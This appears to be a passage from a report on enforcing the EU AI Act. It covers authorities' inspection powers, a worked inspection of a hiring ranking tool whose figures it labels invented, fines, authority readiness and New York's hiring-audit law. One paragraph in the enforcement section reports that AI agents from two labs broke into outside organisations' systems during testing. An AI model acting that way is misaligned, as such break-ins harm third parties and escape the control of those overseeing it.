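| | National authority: the ranking tool | AI Office: a system built on the provider's own model | AI Office: a general-purpose model |
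|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reasoned request | Simple request or binding decision | Request under Article 91 |
| Data and code | Data sets; source code as a late resort | The same, plus orders to explain the system | Access to the model, including source code, under Article 92 |
| Premises | Inspections, announced or not | Inspections, with power to copy records, question staff and seal rooms | No inspection power in Articles 91 and 92 |
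| Outside help | EU testing facilities and scientific experts | Independent experts and auditors | Independent experts |

The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union distinguishes two kinds of information request for AI systems. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct. A request by decision is binding, and the AI Office can enforce it with a periodic penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €730 million, the penalty could reach €100,000 a day.

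The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, which could preserve old test logs that the company would otherwise delete during an investigation. It can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as retesting its tool for certain groups, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. This may correct a fault sooner than a long dispute, but it leaves undecided whether the company broke the law. The AI Office must publish the decision and name the company. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

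Article 91 lets the Commission request a model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. For signatories of the Code of Practice, the AI Office can start from the Model Report, which it receives without having to request it.

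### Equality bodies and trade secrets

Under the amended Article 77, when an equality body asks for the ranking tool's file, the market surveillance authority must obtain any documents it lacks from the provider or deployer. If the documents do not show whether anyone has infringed fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool. The authority must involve the body closely in that test.

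This arrangement spares the company from answering the same question twice, but it makes the equality body dependent on another office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, all member states had named their fundamental rights bodies by 17 June 2026, but six had not yet designated any authority to enforce the Act. An equality body in those six countries would have had nowhere to send its request.

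A provider cannot withhold test data from an inspector by calling it a trade secret. Under Article 78, in the 2024 text held by ETO AGORA, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. A rejected applicant who complains therefore has no right under these provisions to read the file.

Companies under investigation by the AI Office also want to see the evidence against them, which may include a competitor's secrets. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules would let companies access the case file only through outside advisers. The AI Office normally has five years to act on an infringement. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

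### An inspection of the ranking tool

Suppose the company releases its tool in January 2028 and moves to a new version of the licensed language model in June. In March 2029 a hospital rejects a nurse who trained outside the EU, and she complains to the market surveillance authority. She does not need to prove that the tool treated her unfairly, because anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

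The Act requires providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for only six months unless another law requires otherwise. She complains after two months, so the hospital still has the log, which shows that version 1.2 ranked her 212th of 260. The inspector asks the company for its file and compares the documents. The results are invented.

| Question | Documents compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
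| Did the company test this version? | Hospital log, technical file | Yes. The file contains a signed retest of version 1.2 from before its release |
| Did the threshold change after the test? | Timestamped protocol, final report | No. Both allow the tool to place at most 10% of qualified applicants in each group in the bottom half |
| Who accepted the results? | Signatures, record of objections | The head of testing signed. The fairness lead objected that group B, people trained outside the EU, was too small |
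| Did the company do what it promised in reply? | Record of objections, instructions for use | No. The release manager promised that recruiters would read every application from the affected occupations, but the instructions omit this |
| Are the figures right? | Raw logs, test data | Yes. The tool wrongly placed 8 of 100 people from group B in the bottom half, in both tests |

Most of the paperwork is in order, but a hurried inspector might stop at the missing instruction and overlook the sample size. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for group B could be as high as 15%, so the file does not show that the tool meets the company's own limit for that group.

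The authority therefore repeats the test with more people. It obtains applications from 400 qualified people in group B through several hospitals, and two experienced recruiters confirm the grades without seeing the tool's rankings. The tool places 56 of them, or 14%, in the bottom half, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 17.7%. Even the lower end of that interval is above the company's limit. The authority should also retest group A, because the new language model may have made the tool worse for everyone.

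This test would be harder if group B were an ethnic group, because the authority would need a legal basis for using sensitive data. The test also requires statisticians and recruiters, whom a small authority may not have. Article 84 requires the European Commission to designate facilities that support authorities with AI testing, and authorities can also consult the Act's scientific panel.

### Correction, withdrawal and fines

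The authority can now use Article 79, which covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If such a system breaches the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* limits to 15 working days. The company could hardly retrain the tool and test it on hundreds of new applicants in that time. It would probably first stop using the tool to rank applications for nursing posts, then work on the model.

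The correction has to cover every customer in the EU, not just the hospital in the complaint. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the other EU countries. The measure counts as justified if neither another country's authority nor the Commission objects within three months. If one objects, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the measure was justified.

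The company might argue that it complied with the Act because the Act sets no accuracy figure and its measured error rate of 8% was below its own limit. Article 82 weakens that defence. After consulting the relevant rights body, an authority can require measures against a risk to fundamental rights even if it finds that the high-risk system complies with the Act.

Under Article 80, an authority can reclassify a system as high-risk if its provider wrongly claimed an exemption. If the company's CV formatter began sorting applicants by "best match" and the company still called it a preparatory tool, the authority could require the company to meet all the high-risk duties. It could also fine the company for misclassifying the tool to avoid those duties.

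Article 83 covers formal non-compliance, such as a missing CE mark, an incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing database entry or a technical file that the provider cannot produce. The authority sets a deadline to correct the fault and can take the system off the market if the provider misses it. These faults are easy to prove because they don't require rerunning any tests. An understaffed authority may be tempted to check little else, in which case a discriminatory tool would pass if its paperwork was in order.

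Article 99 sets the maximum fines for providers of AI systems. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts in each row for large companies, and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The last column shows the maximum for a small company with worldwide turnover of €12 million.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Small company in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €840,000 |
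| Breach of the provider's duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €360,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €120,000 |

The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling on fines to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines, which may give a model supplier a reason to sign the written agreement the company needs for its file.

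For the small company, the largest possible fine for breaching its duties is close to the Commission study's upper estimate of the cost of setting up a quality management system. A firm that thought an inspection unlikely might skip the system and risk the fine. But losing the right to sell its only product would hurt it much more than the fine.

Providers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 101, the higher amount applies.

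### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list named single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries. The Commission's page marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

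By mid-June, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and an authority to supervise notified bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had made partial progress. The consultant Brinsa found in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) that the Commission's list still had gaps after a 7 September update.

The law firm CMS gives a very different impression in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its figure probably includes every regulator with a role in some product or sector, such as insurance supervisors and electoral authorities. It shows how widely countries may divide the work, but probably few of these bodies have staff who could rerun a test of a language model.

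Article 74 of the Act divides some inspections among different authorities. A financial supervisor will usually inspect a bank's credit-scoring program, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies will inspect AI used by the police. These authorities know their sectors well, but each will need people who understand test records. The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate staff and money but does not specify a number of inspectors.

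The European AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work, met on 17 September 2026. According to Brinsa, the agenda included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents, cooperation between inspectors and the assessment of systems before release. Brinsa takes this as a sign that the regulator has a caseload, but the agenda is weak evidence of that because authorities can discuss priorities before opening any cases.

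### Enforcement since August 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a fine, a withdrawal or a finding of non-compliance under the Act. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody has inspected a technical file under them. The only known enforcement is requests for information to developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that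 had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) also gives the figure of more than 30 but dates the requests themselves to 1 September. The difference matters mainly for calculating a company's deadline to respond.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the August round.

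Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act largely exempts testing before release, and at least some of the break-ins happened during tests. If the exemption applied, the AI Office might have no power over the kind of incident that most clearly reveals a model's dangers.

The incidents also showed how little the EU knew. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the journalist 高 (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, the MEP who led Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. The same report describes three new reporting channels: a complaint form for the public, one for firms that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The company behind the ranking tool could use the second form if its supplier withheld documentation.

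### New York City's hiring law

New York City offers the closest precedent for inspecting recruitment software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of one group and 40% of the group it selects most often, the first group's "impact ratio" is 0.75. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum.

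*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers using automated hiring tools. About five months after the law took effect, they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether this applies, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or considers its tool exempt.

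Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers with bad results had good reason not to publish them. An employer that did not publish risked fines of at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could lead to a costlier discrimination lawsuit.

More audits appeared later, but they remained rare. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that were public by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

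The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city agency, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

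The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. It regulates the developer as well as the employer, and the provider's stated purpose determines the risk category, so an employer cannot escape the rules by saying that it gives the ranking little weight. Providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks must register, but a provider that wrongly believes its product lies outside Annex III would not appear in the database.

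Inspectors in the EU could easily repeat the New York agency's other mistakes. An applicant may not know where to complain in a country without a contact point, and an inspector without technical help may miss a sample that is too small. *Null Compliance* and the Comptroller's repeat of the agency's reviews were possible because the bias audits were supposed to be public. Under the AI Act the files are confidential, so if an authority reviewed 32 of them and overlooked 16 problems, outsiders would probably never find out.

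### Announced visits and outside audits in the EU

Inspectors can miss fraud if they see only what a manufacturer presents, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment of February 2017, TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants in that period. The French authorities established the fraud in 2010.

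The Court held that the rules at the time did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or check business records, although the body had to act on signs of non-compliance. The documents described an approved product that the company was not always making. A ranking tool's file could likewise describe a careful scoring method while customers use a different one. An inspector who runs CVs through an ordinary customer account would be more likely to notice the difference than one who reads the file at the company's office.

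The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large online platforms to undergo outside audits. Recital 32 of the Omnibus makes these audits, with the platform's own risk assessment, the starting point for examining AI built into such a platform. If a very large professional network added a ranking tool to its site, the AI Office would already have an outside auditor's report when it began examining the tool.

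That report would help only if the auditor had examined the ranking itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) found that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor could therefore examine a tool using real applications, another could examine the same tool using only the vendor's summary, and both could call the result an audit.
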